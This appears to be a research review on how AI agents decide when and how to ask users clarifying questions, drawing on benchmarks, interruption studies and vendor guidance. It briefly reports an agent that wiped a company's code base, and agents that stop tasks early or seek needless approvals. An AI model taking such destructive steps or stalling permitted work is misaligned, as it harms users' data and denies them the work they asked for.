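- diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, worth 10 points;
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices;
- buying a product after the researchers had removed details from the request.

The table gives scores for GPT-4.1 when 0.05 points were deducted for each question. The guessing score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. The other two tasks have a maximum of about 1.

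| Method | Guessing | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Let the model decide when to ask | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 9.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The value-of-information method did best on guessing and flights, and it needed no tuning for each task. On shopping, the agent would have done slightly better by never asking. When the penalty per question was only 0.01 points, asking up to 20 questions per game scored 14.40 on guessing, just above the method's 14.14. Weighing each question therefore helped most when the penalty was large enough to matter but not so large that the agent should avoid asking.

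Two of the games show how the stakes affect the decision. In a medical diagnosis game, the model's confidence in irritable bowel syndrome reached 90% after nine questions. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there and been wrong. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70 points, kept going, and reached the correct diagnosis after 13 questions. In an animal game, the same agent stopped after eight questions with only 55% confidence, because another question was worth no more than its cost, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The agent with the threshold asked 17 questions before making the same guess.

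Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions they show occurred when the penalty for asking was highest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 points per question, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would average at least as much as it could get by acting at once, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The model therefore probably overestimated what it would learn.

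### The user's goal as a hidden variable

Assistance games, introduced earlier as a way to formalise a machine's work towards someone else's goal, cover the whole exchange between user and agent. Both players receive the same reward, but only the user knows the goal that determines it. The agent can take actions or send messages, so asking a question is one move among others. Everything the user does gives the agent evidence about the goal, and the agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

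new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × probability that a user with that goal would do this

The second factor requires a model of the user, that is, an assumption about how people with different goals behave.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to language models in a method called REVOIR. The model generates several descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the results of asking and of acting. Unlike Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR accounts for what the agent could learn by acting first and letting the user correct it.

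Suppose the user is waiting for a draft of the quarterly report and would notice the wrong months in its heading. If correcting them takes five minutes rather than 40, the expected loss at p = 0.7 is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should send the draft without asking. If the report is going straight to the board, the agent should ask, even though it is just as sure what the user means.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model as the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, two alternatives that tried to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In an experiment with a small Llama model, letting the user correct answers, rather than treating them as final, reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method.

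More reasoning didn't reliably help a model decide when to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini was set above low reasoning effort, agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning asked very few questions, and their accuracy improved unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think these models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed to ask.

In a second test, agents did household tasks, such as making an omelette, for people with preferences they hadn't stated, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other people's preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

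### When the model of the user is wrong

An agent with a wrong model of the user can misread ordinary behaviour as strong evidence. Suppose the report agent starts out 70% sure that the user means calendar quarters. It assumes that anyone who meant fiscal quarters would say so nine times out of ten, and that anyone who meant calendar quarters would just write "third quarter". When it reads "third quarter", its confidence in the calendar reading rises to:

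0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 96%

The expected loss is now 1.6 minutes, so the agent proceeds. But people who have worked to one fiscal calendar for years rarely mention it. If they leave it out nine times out of ten, the correct figure is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 72%. The expected loss is then 11 minutes, and the agent should have asked. This resembles the breakdown Klein and colleagues describe, in which the user takes the agent's failure to ask as confirmation that it knows.

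The calculation also fails if the person's true goal isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. An agent that considers only calendar quarters assigns that reading a probability of 1, so it calculates no benefit from asking which months the person means. The agent therefore has to use the methods in the previous section to look for other readings before it does the calculation.

An agent that assumes users answer carefully will treat a distracted "yes" as near proof that its guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the question has taken the user's time and made the agent more confident in its mistake. This is most dangerous just before an irreversible action, when the agent may rely on that "yes" as approval.

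Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR was robust to an inaccurate user model, and they also tested it with an inattentive simulated user. The robustness is encouraging, but language models served as both the simulated users and the agent's user model, so the two may share assumptions about how people reply. They name testing with real users as an important next step.

### What asking too little costs

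Misunderstandings probably lead most often to wasted work, since the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task. Wrong results that nobody notices may do more harm, because the user acts on them.

How much a question helps depends on the task. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 on flight choices with no questions and 0.36, before the deduction for asking, with about one and a half questions per choice. On shopping, about three questions raised its score only from 0.54 to 0.63, evidently because many of its guesses were already good enough.

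The most serious harm comes from actions the user can't reverse. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent that spends money in ways the user didn't intend or leaks their address, and a coding agent that overwrites family photos, but these examples don't show how often such harm occurs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a real case from 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run. That agent arguably needed approval for a destructive step more than it needed a clearer goal.

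### What asking too much costs

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people compensated by working faster and finished their tasks sooner, with no loss of quality, but experienced more stress, frustration and time pressure. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites the study for the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions, which could give the mistaken impression that the interrupted people fell behind.

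This complicates the worked example, where c is three minutes of the user's time, because a user interrupted by an agent might finish the day's work on schedule and still be worse off. The study predates AI agents, so it can't provide a value for c, but it suggests that a developer who measures only completion times will underestimate the cost of questions.

The experiments with language models don't supply a value either. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies the effort involved. In their test on factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to a message within a word budget, then a penalty that grows with each message's length beyond it. Neither approach accounts for fatigue, which would make the tenth question of the afternoon more burdensome than the first. The burden of a question and the value of its answer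 also change during a task.

Fatigue can also make the answers worse, and many developers in the same survey already approved some actions without looking closely. Suppose a question would be worth 4 minutes if the reply were perfectly reliable. If there is a 90% chance that the user reads it properly and settles the matter, the question is worth 3.6 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes it takes from the user. If earlier needless questions have reduced that chance to 50%, it is worth only 2 minutes. An agent that asks too many questions therefore makes its later ones less valuable, including the important ones.

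Some questions also intrude on the user's privacy. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, to become more certain. They recommend that agents collect as little of it as possible and let users decline a question or tell the agent to proceed without an answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, it says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles a value-of-information test, in which a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the action.

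OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times, most recently in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. On his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. It should also check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection.

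The new Spec also limits what a model may do with a confident prediction. For example, the model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under the simple rule, the agent proceeds whenever p is high enough, even when the user would want to make the choice personally.

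Other parts of the new Spec could reduce the need for questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. In the report example, a model that remembered a conversation about the fiscal calendar might not need to ask. Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't overgeneralise from such context or let it override the details of a request. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

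Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers who build products on that model, warns that the model sometimes stops long tasks before the work is done. The model may end with a list of what remains, an offer to continue, or a report of an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low or medium effort settings. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to "avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for". The guide also covers agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

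By the simple rule, Anthropic is right to discourage offers to continue. The user has already asked for the whole report, so p is close to 1 and "Shall I carry on?" is worth almost nothing. The user still has to reply, which could delay the work by perhaps an hour if they are away. A question about which months to cover is different, because the user's request doesn't answer it.

OpenAI gives general principles for its models, while Anthropic helps developers correct specific behaviour in one model, so their difference in emphasis doesn't show that they disagree about when to ask. Neither gives a numerical threshold, which leaves developers to judge how much a question burdens their users. A developer who adds Anthropic's instruction should check that it doesn't suppress useful questions, because in tests by Trinh and colleagues, changing the instructions greatly altered how often the same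 agent asked.

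## When in a task to ask

An agent can ask about the goal too early or too late, which makes the user's answer less useful. If it asks too early, it may not know what to ask, because many gaps appear only as it explores the material. For example, it may not know that refunds will be a problem until it opens the ledger. If it asks too late, it may have to redo its work. An agent that has built every table on July to September will have to rebuild them all if the user wanted different months.

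### How work built on a guess lowers the value of an answer

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses the cost of waiting as a limit on the value of information (VOI):

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

In the quarterly-report example, the terms work as follows:

- VOI(0) is what the missing fact is worth before the agent starts. When the agent was 70% sure which months the user meant and a mistake would waste 40 minutes, this came to 12 minutes.
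- C(t) is the agent's commitment after t actions, meaning the fraction of those actions that depended on the missing fact. If six of its first ten actions used the July-to-September figures, C is 0.6.
- VOI(t) is what the fact is still worth at that point. Here it is at most 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 minutes.

A question that takes 3 minutes of the user's time could still be worth asking. If eight of the ten actions had depended on the months, the limit would be 2.4 minutes, and the question would take too long to be worth asking.

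The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. That is true of sending an email to the board, but an agent can recompute a table in seconds, and the user would surely prefer a late question to a wrong report. The definition of C also gives an odd result when the agent's first action depends on the missing fact. C is then already 1, so under the formula the answer is worth nothing, even though the whole task lies ahead. The formula gives a reason to expect the value of an answer to fall during the task, but it is less useful for calculating that value.

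Its more useful prediction is that some facts lose value faster than others as the agent learns them later. What the user wants produced affects nearly every action, so learning it late should help little. The location of the data affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find the data without asking. Rules are an awkward case because an agent can break one for an hour without noticing, and a late correction can introduce new errors. In one budget task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and some made rounding and formatting mistakes while converting what they had already written.

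### Tasks with a known piece missing

Testing these predictions requires tasks in which the researchers know exactly what is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 of them from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which consists of short tasks with software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix real software issues. Their method has three steps:

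1. A language model marks each piece of information in a complete instruction. It scores how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one.
2. The model deletes one or two pieces, favouring those that are harmful to get wrong and hard to guess, and smooths over the sentence.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times. Pu and colleagues call the gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if every attempt succeeds.

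They also discard versions that became a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

They sort the missing information into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the agent lacks | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | A table and a half-page summary |
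| Constraint | Rules, limits and time ranges | No customer names |
| Input | Where to find the data | The closed ledger |
| Context | Terms, conventions and background | The fiscal year begins in February |

The meaning of "third quarter" falls between two of these, because it sets a time range but depends on a company convention.

The next table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over the models Pu and colleagues tested.

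| Benchmark | Complete instruction | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

MCP-Atlas gives the cleanest comparison because each altered task comes from a different original, while the 85 versions from TheAgentCompany come from only 13 original tasks. On the outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time when it had no way to ask and 70% when it had one.

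Removing a detail did less harm than replacing it with a vague phrase. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 30% of cases when the detail was missing and 19% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent can notice a missing detail but tends to make a confident assumption about a vague one. "Third quarter" probably leads to the same kind of assumption, since it looks like a complete specification.

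The agent's beliefs about the user's time also affected how often it asked and how much asking helped. When told that the user was waiting for questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, and being able to ask raised its average progress by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. It asked fewer than half as many questions and lost about a third of the benefit, which is reasonable if the executive's time is valuable.

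### Supplying the missing fact at different times

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* took 84 of these tasks and varied when the agent received the missing fact. The researchers first measured how many actions each model needed with the complete instruction. They then gave the model the incomplete instruction and inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The agent couldn't ask questions. There were 6,048 runs in total, with three attempts per condition, including runs with the complete instruction and runs in which the agent never received the fact.

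GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. The table again shows the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts.

| Missing fact and benchmark | Complete instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
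| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, a fact about the user's goal kept almost all of its value if the agent learned it 10% of the way through a task, but had none by 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to discard several actions. When they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished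 in the wrong format.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, a goal fact supplied at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the gain from having it at the start. Code is easy to reopen and edit, which may explain much of this. The measurement also makes late answers look more useful than they are, because some of these tasks took a single action with the complete instruction, so all five messages arrived at once. An agent working from an incomplete instruction may also take longer than the original run, so "90%" may come well before the end.

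The benchmarks do not all support the claim in the paper's abstract that supplying any type of fact after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four types of fact still helped at 70% and 90%. On MCP-Atlas, late goal facts made no difference. The clearest drop below the baseline was for input facts at 90%, from 0.33 to 0.25, based on 28 combinations of task and model. A larger drop, for context facts at 70%, is based on five combinations.

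The samples are too small to show how late in a task an agent can usefully ask. Supplying a fact produced a statistically significant improvement only when it was an outcome-critical goal or constraint, and only up to 30% of the way through the run. The results in the table are noisy, and several groups did better with a fact supplied during the work than with the complete instruction. TheAgentCompany provides little evidence about goals because the agents mostly failed even when they had everything they needed.

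The researchers also argue that the timing pattern comes from the tasks rather than the models, because the models' results correlate. But two models can agree on which tasks are hard without agreeing on when a fact is useful. The correlations were strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing had almost no effect on goal tasks.

Wasted work gives a clearer reason to ask early. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions that didn't appear in the run with the complete instruction rose from 0.7 when the missing fact came 10% of the way through the task to 10.4 when it came at 90%. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share of actions taken before the fact came rose from zero to 22%. These figures are upper limits because some of those actions may have been useful exploration. Even if an agent eventually fixes its code, the user has had to wait while it built the wrong version.

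### When models chose to ask

In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, three models could ask questions on their own initiative. Their prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in about half of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, first asking halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models have since been superseded, so these figures describe models from early 2026 and are not a guide to current agents.

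The study concludes that no frontier model asked within the best window. This conclusion fits goal facts if the window from MCP-Atlas applies, but the sessions used office tasks, which showed no such window. For input facts, the study's window extends to about 50%, and GPT-5.2 asked within it on average. Calling GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" is also questionable, because every task had something missing, although agents could sometimes manage without it.

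Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Claude asked questions later and less often. The researchers suggest that a question's quality may matter more than its timing or frequency, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### When people mind being interrupted

The timing experiment delivered each fact without burdening anyone. But a real question interrupts a person, and people mind this more at some moments than at others. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers treated the points that most people agreed on as good moments to interrupt.

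Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web while a full-screen news quiz occasionally appeared. A good moment was just after correcting a spelling mistake, for example, and a bad one was halfway through typing the correction. When the quiz appeared at bad moments, annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher than at good ones, and people rated the software as less respectful of their work. Adamczyk and Bailey found no significant difference in how long the tasks took or how quickly people resumed them, though they recorded times only to the nearest second.

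A larger experiment did find an effect on performance. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers or filling in a form. Half were interrupted during these tasks and half received the same interruptions between them, so the total work was the same. Those interrupted during a task took 3% to 27% longer on it, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. The tasks lasted about 30 seconds, so delaying the interruption by a few seconds was enough to avoid most of the harm.

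Interruptions seem to disrupt people less when they come at bigger breaks in a task. In *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, students planned a trip, and interruptions between its major stages were little different from no interruption at all. Interruptions between small steps slowed their return to the task and raised frustration. Whether students were interrupted once or three times made no difference, which suggests that a few well-timed questions may disrupt people less than one badly timed question.

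Studies of AI coding assistants have had similar findings. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) observed 18 computer science students using an assistant that offered help unprompted. The students engaged with it 73% of the time when it offered help after they pasted in or changed several lines at once, and 67% of the time when it did so after they ran their program. It also offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the assumption that an idle programmer has attention to spare, but this worked badly because the students were usually thinking.

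Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work. The assistant offered suggestions at three points:

| When the assistant offered help | Times | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed finished code | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
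| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The second row is closest to a clarification question. One developer was surprised that "simplify" wasn't enough for the AI to act on, so a person who thinks their request is clear may not welcome a question about it, even at a convenient time. But the assistant was offering to improve code quality, and people can ignore such an offer more safely than a question about their goal.

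### Asking at the start, at milestones and before irreversible steps

If an agent already knows that it lacks some fact about the user's goal, it should ask at the start of the task. The user has just written the request, so they are still present and thinking about it, and they have probably just reached a break in their own work. The timing experiment couldn't measure this advantage.

Its weakness is that the agent hasn't seen much yet. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compromises by letting a coding agent inspect the client's materials and ask about unclear requirements, but the agent must finish asking before it starts building. This would let the report agent find the fiscal calendar, or a conflict between the board's template and the user's instructions. It would still miss problems that appear only when the agent tries to add up the figures.

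Milestones are a natural place for an agent to ask questions. After extracting the sales data, for example, it can ask about refunds before calculating any totals. But a milestone is a break in the agent's work, and the interruption studies concern breaks in the user's work. The user may be halfway through a sentence in another document when the agent finishes extracting the data. Most agents can't see this, but they can leave the question where the user will find it and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

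The order of the work therefore matters as much as the timing of the question. The report agent could extract the whole year's sales, set up the template and check for missing entries before it needs to know which months to use. C in the formula stays at zero during these steps, and the user can reply an hour later without wasting any work. The deadline for a question is the first step that depends on its answer, which may come 2% of the way through one task and 80% of the way through another.

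The last chance to ask is just before an irreversible step, such as emailing the board, and many developers want a pause there anyway. But a check at that point prevents only the harm from the step itself. If the agent first mentions the months when it asks for permission to send, the user can stop the email but has already waited for a report that the agent must redo.

### Putting questions together

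Asking several questions in one message saves the user from returning to the conversation for each one. Suppose the user needs two minutes to switch attention to a message and one minute to answer each question. Three questions then take nine minutes if sent separately and five if sent together.

Some tests reward asking early. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents and calculated the average turn in which each obtained the missing requirements. An agent that gets five answers from its first message scores 1, while an agent that gets them one per turn scores 3. Scores ranged from 1.49 for GPT-5-Coder, the best, to 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The measure ignores how hard each message is to read, so an agent could do well by opening with a long questionnaire.

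*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) includes reading effort in its measure of how much of the user's attention an agent's messages take. Each message takes one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read, for example because it bundles several requests, and up to one more if the question is unnecessary. Even with the addition for bundling, one message with three questions never takes more attention than three separate messages, because it takes at most three units and they take at least three. It is uncertain whether users would agree. When people judged which of two conversations took more effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time, but only for conversations with the same number of messages.

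A badly written batch of questions can also fail to get the answers the agent needs. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common fault it found was the compound question, which combines several requests. A short numbered list that the user can answer with "1 yes, 2 August to October" probably avoids most of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a strict limit of one to three messages per task, with eight models and a simulated customer. The limit reduced the demand on the customer's attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Just telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand much less. The limit doesn't apply to confirmations that the rules require, so an agent never has to choose between asking about a preference and confirming a payment. It does have to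 decide whether to save a question for later, because if it uses its only question to ask about the months, it has to guess about refunds.

Waiting to batch questions is usually a mistake if the agent keeps building on its guess. Suppose it hopes to add a question about refunds, so it holds back the one about months until half of its actions have depended on them. By the formula, the answer is then worth at most 6 minutes instead of 12, so waiting loses at least 6 minutes of value to save 2 minutes of switching. But a question about the colour of a table heading can wait for the next message, because the agent can change the colour at any time.

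## Ways to check understanding

An agent must choose how to check its understanding. For a quarterly report, it could ask which months to cover, say that it will cover August to October, or send a draft table and wait for a reaction. These methods require different work from the user, and some replies are much better evidence of understanding than others.

| Form | In the quarterly report | What the agent learns | What the user has to do | How it fails |
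|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the report for?" | The goal in the user's own words | Compose an answer | The answer doesn't touch the gap |
| Question about one detail | "Which months should it cover?" | That detail | Write a few words | The agent asks about the wrong detail |
| Choice of readings | "July to September, or August to October?" | Which listed reading fits best | Pick one | The right reading isn't listed |
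| Restatement | "I'll cover August to October for the board. Is that right?" | Whether the user objects | Read it and say "yes" | The user agrees without reading |
| Plan for approval | Six steps, from opening the ledger to drafting the summary | Whether the user objects to the method | Read and judge every step | The steps look sensible but rest on a wrong assumption |
| Partial result | A table with one month filled in | How the user reacts to real output | Inspect it | The error doesn't show |
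| Stated assumption | "I'm using August to October unless you tell me otherwise" | A lot from a correction, little from silence | Read it, and reply only if it is wrong | The user never sees it |

### How people choose

People face the same choice when they don't follow what someone has said. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages, including Lao, Russian and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three types of signal made up 92% of cases in the average language:

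- **Open request.** "Huh?" signals a problem without locating it.
- **Restricted request.** "Who?" picks out the part that needs fixing.
- **Restricted offer.** "She had a boy?" proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm.

In all 12 languages, people tended to use the most specific type of repair request they could. In good conditions, the estimated chance of an open request was 39%. It rose to 76–78% when there was noise, people talked over each other, or the listener was busy with something else. When a first attempt at repair had failed, the chance fell below 20%.

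A selfish listener would always say "huh?" and make the speaker repeat everything. A restricted offer, in which the listener says what they think the speaker meant, takes the listener more effort, but the speaker can answer it with "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that the listener's request and the speaker's reply together were on average about as long as the remark they repaired. This fits the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to minimize their combined effort.

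An agent has even more reason to be specific, because it can write a precise question with almost no effort. It also has the user's exact words in front of it, so it rarely has the excuse of not having heard. "Could you clarify your request?" is the written equivalent of "huh?", and it leaves the user to work out what was unclear. The rate of repair is less applicable to agents. A repair between friends takes seconds, so the figure isn't a reason for an agent to interrupt its user every 1.4 minutes.

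### Questions and choices

An open question can bring out things the agent would not have thought to ask about, such as the decision the board has to make. But the user has to compose the answer, and it may not fill the gap in the agent's understanding. For example, the user might reply "It's for Friday's meeting" without mentioning months.

A question about one detail, such as "Which months?", is easier to answer. If the agent doesn't reveal its own guess, the reply is also good evidence, because the user has to supply the fact rather than approve the guess. Users seem to welcome such questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, and half of them wanted more clarifying questions. One, who had asked for restaurant recommendations,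 would have liked the agent to ask about budget and whether they were vegan.

Offering a choice of answers is quicker still, and it was the most common reason Claude Code stopped in Anthropic's data. Its weakness is that the agent writes the list and may leave out what the person wants. In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, but ticket prices changed from day to day. Three participants noticed, and between them they wanted to use the average price, the highest price, or only weekend prices. If the agent had asked "average or highest?", the person who wanted weekend prices might have settled for one of those, and the agent would have recorded a preference that person didn't hold.

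The same could happen with the report if the agent asked, "July to September, or the year to date?" A user in a hurry might pick the first because it sounds like a quarter. Adding "or something else" helps only if the user stops to think of other options. Four participants ran into a similar limit when Magentic-UI asked them to approve or reject an action and they wanted to propose a different one.

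### Why "yes" can mean little

A restatement lets the user catch a wrong reading, but "yes" is informative only if the user would have said "no" to a mistake. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the user means calendar quarters and writes, "I'll cover July to September, OK?" Assume that everyone who means calendar quarters says yes. If half of those who mean fiscal quarters skim the message and also say yes, the agent's confidence after a "yes" should be:

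0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 82%

That confidence is still below the 92.5% the agent needed to go ahead in the earlier example. If only one in ten of them skimmed, a "yes" would raise its confidence to 96%. If the agent had instead written "I'll prepare the third-quarter report, OK?", everyone would have said yes, so the answer should have left its confidence at 70%.

Very short restatements can also be ambiguous. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of repair in Vietnamese, reviews five common ways of starting a repair in English. One is to repeat part of what the speaker said, as in "Third quarter?" The computational linguist Matthew Purver classified clarification requests by meaning as well as wording, and the same wording can have different meanings. An agent that says "Third quarter?" might be asking whether the user really said those words, what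 the phrase refers to, or whether it has understood the whole request. A user who takes it the first way will say "yes", and the agent still won't know which months to cover.

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines, distinguish two ways of confirming what a caller said. In explicit confirmation, the system asks, "You want to fly to Boston, is that right?" In implicit confirmation, it includes what it understood in the next question, such as "What time do you want to fly to Boston?" Implicit confirmation saves a turn if the system understood correctly, but otherwise the caller has to notice the error, ignore the question and correct a point the system didn't ask about.

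An agent confirms the date range implicitly when it asks, "Should I subtract refunds from the August-to-October sales?" The user might answer the question about refunds without noticing the months. Implicit confirmation therefore suits facts the agent is already fairly sure of, but explicit confirmation is safer when most of the work depends on the fact.

A stated assumption takes the least effort from a user who agrees with it, because they don't have to reply. The agent then has only the user's silence as evidence. According to Articulab's *Conversational Grounding*, a research group's account of its own work, people in text conversations tend to show understanding by moving on, whereas in speech they say "mhm" or "yeah". But a silent user may also not have read the assumption. Stated assumptions therefore work best where the user will see them before they matter, such as at the top of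 a draft, and where a mistake is easy to fix. They are a poor way to get permission for an action that is hard to undo, such as emailing the board.

Articulab also warns of an "illusion of grounding", in which a language model writes something like "Okay, I got it" without having understood what the user said. Such a reply doesn't check understanding, because it gives the user nothing to correct.

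### Saying what the agent chose and how sure it is

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested what an agent's message must contain for a person to catch its mistakes. They reused recordings from their earlier puzzle experiment, in which a person told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place but could not see its board. Each of 210 new participants took that person's point of view. They read the conversation up to one of the model's replies, then said how likely the model was to have picked the right piece and whether they would accept the move or step in. The model was right on only about 36% of these turns.

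Different groups saw different versions of the same moves:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model itself was unsure | 60% | 50% |
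| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages often repeated the person's vague description, and participants who read them couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the messages described the piece precisely, participants were much less likely to accept wrong moves and no less likely to accept right ones. This is direct evidence that paraphrasing is a better check than repeating, at least for picking out objects.

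Expressing doubt helped further when the researchers chose which moves to attach it to, but they knew which moves were wrong, and an agent in real use doesn't. When GPT-4.1's own uncertainty determined the placement, 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones carried expressions of doubt. Participants accepted only 49% of those 13 right moves, compared with 87% with the description alone. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that carried no warning (62% instead of 56%), possibly because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, though a difference that small could be chance. Overall, they were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description.

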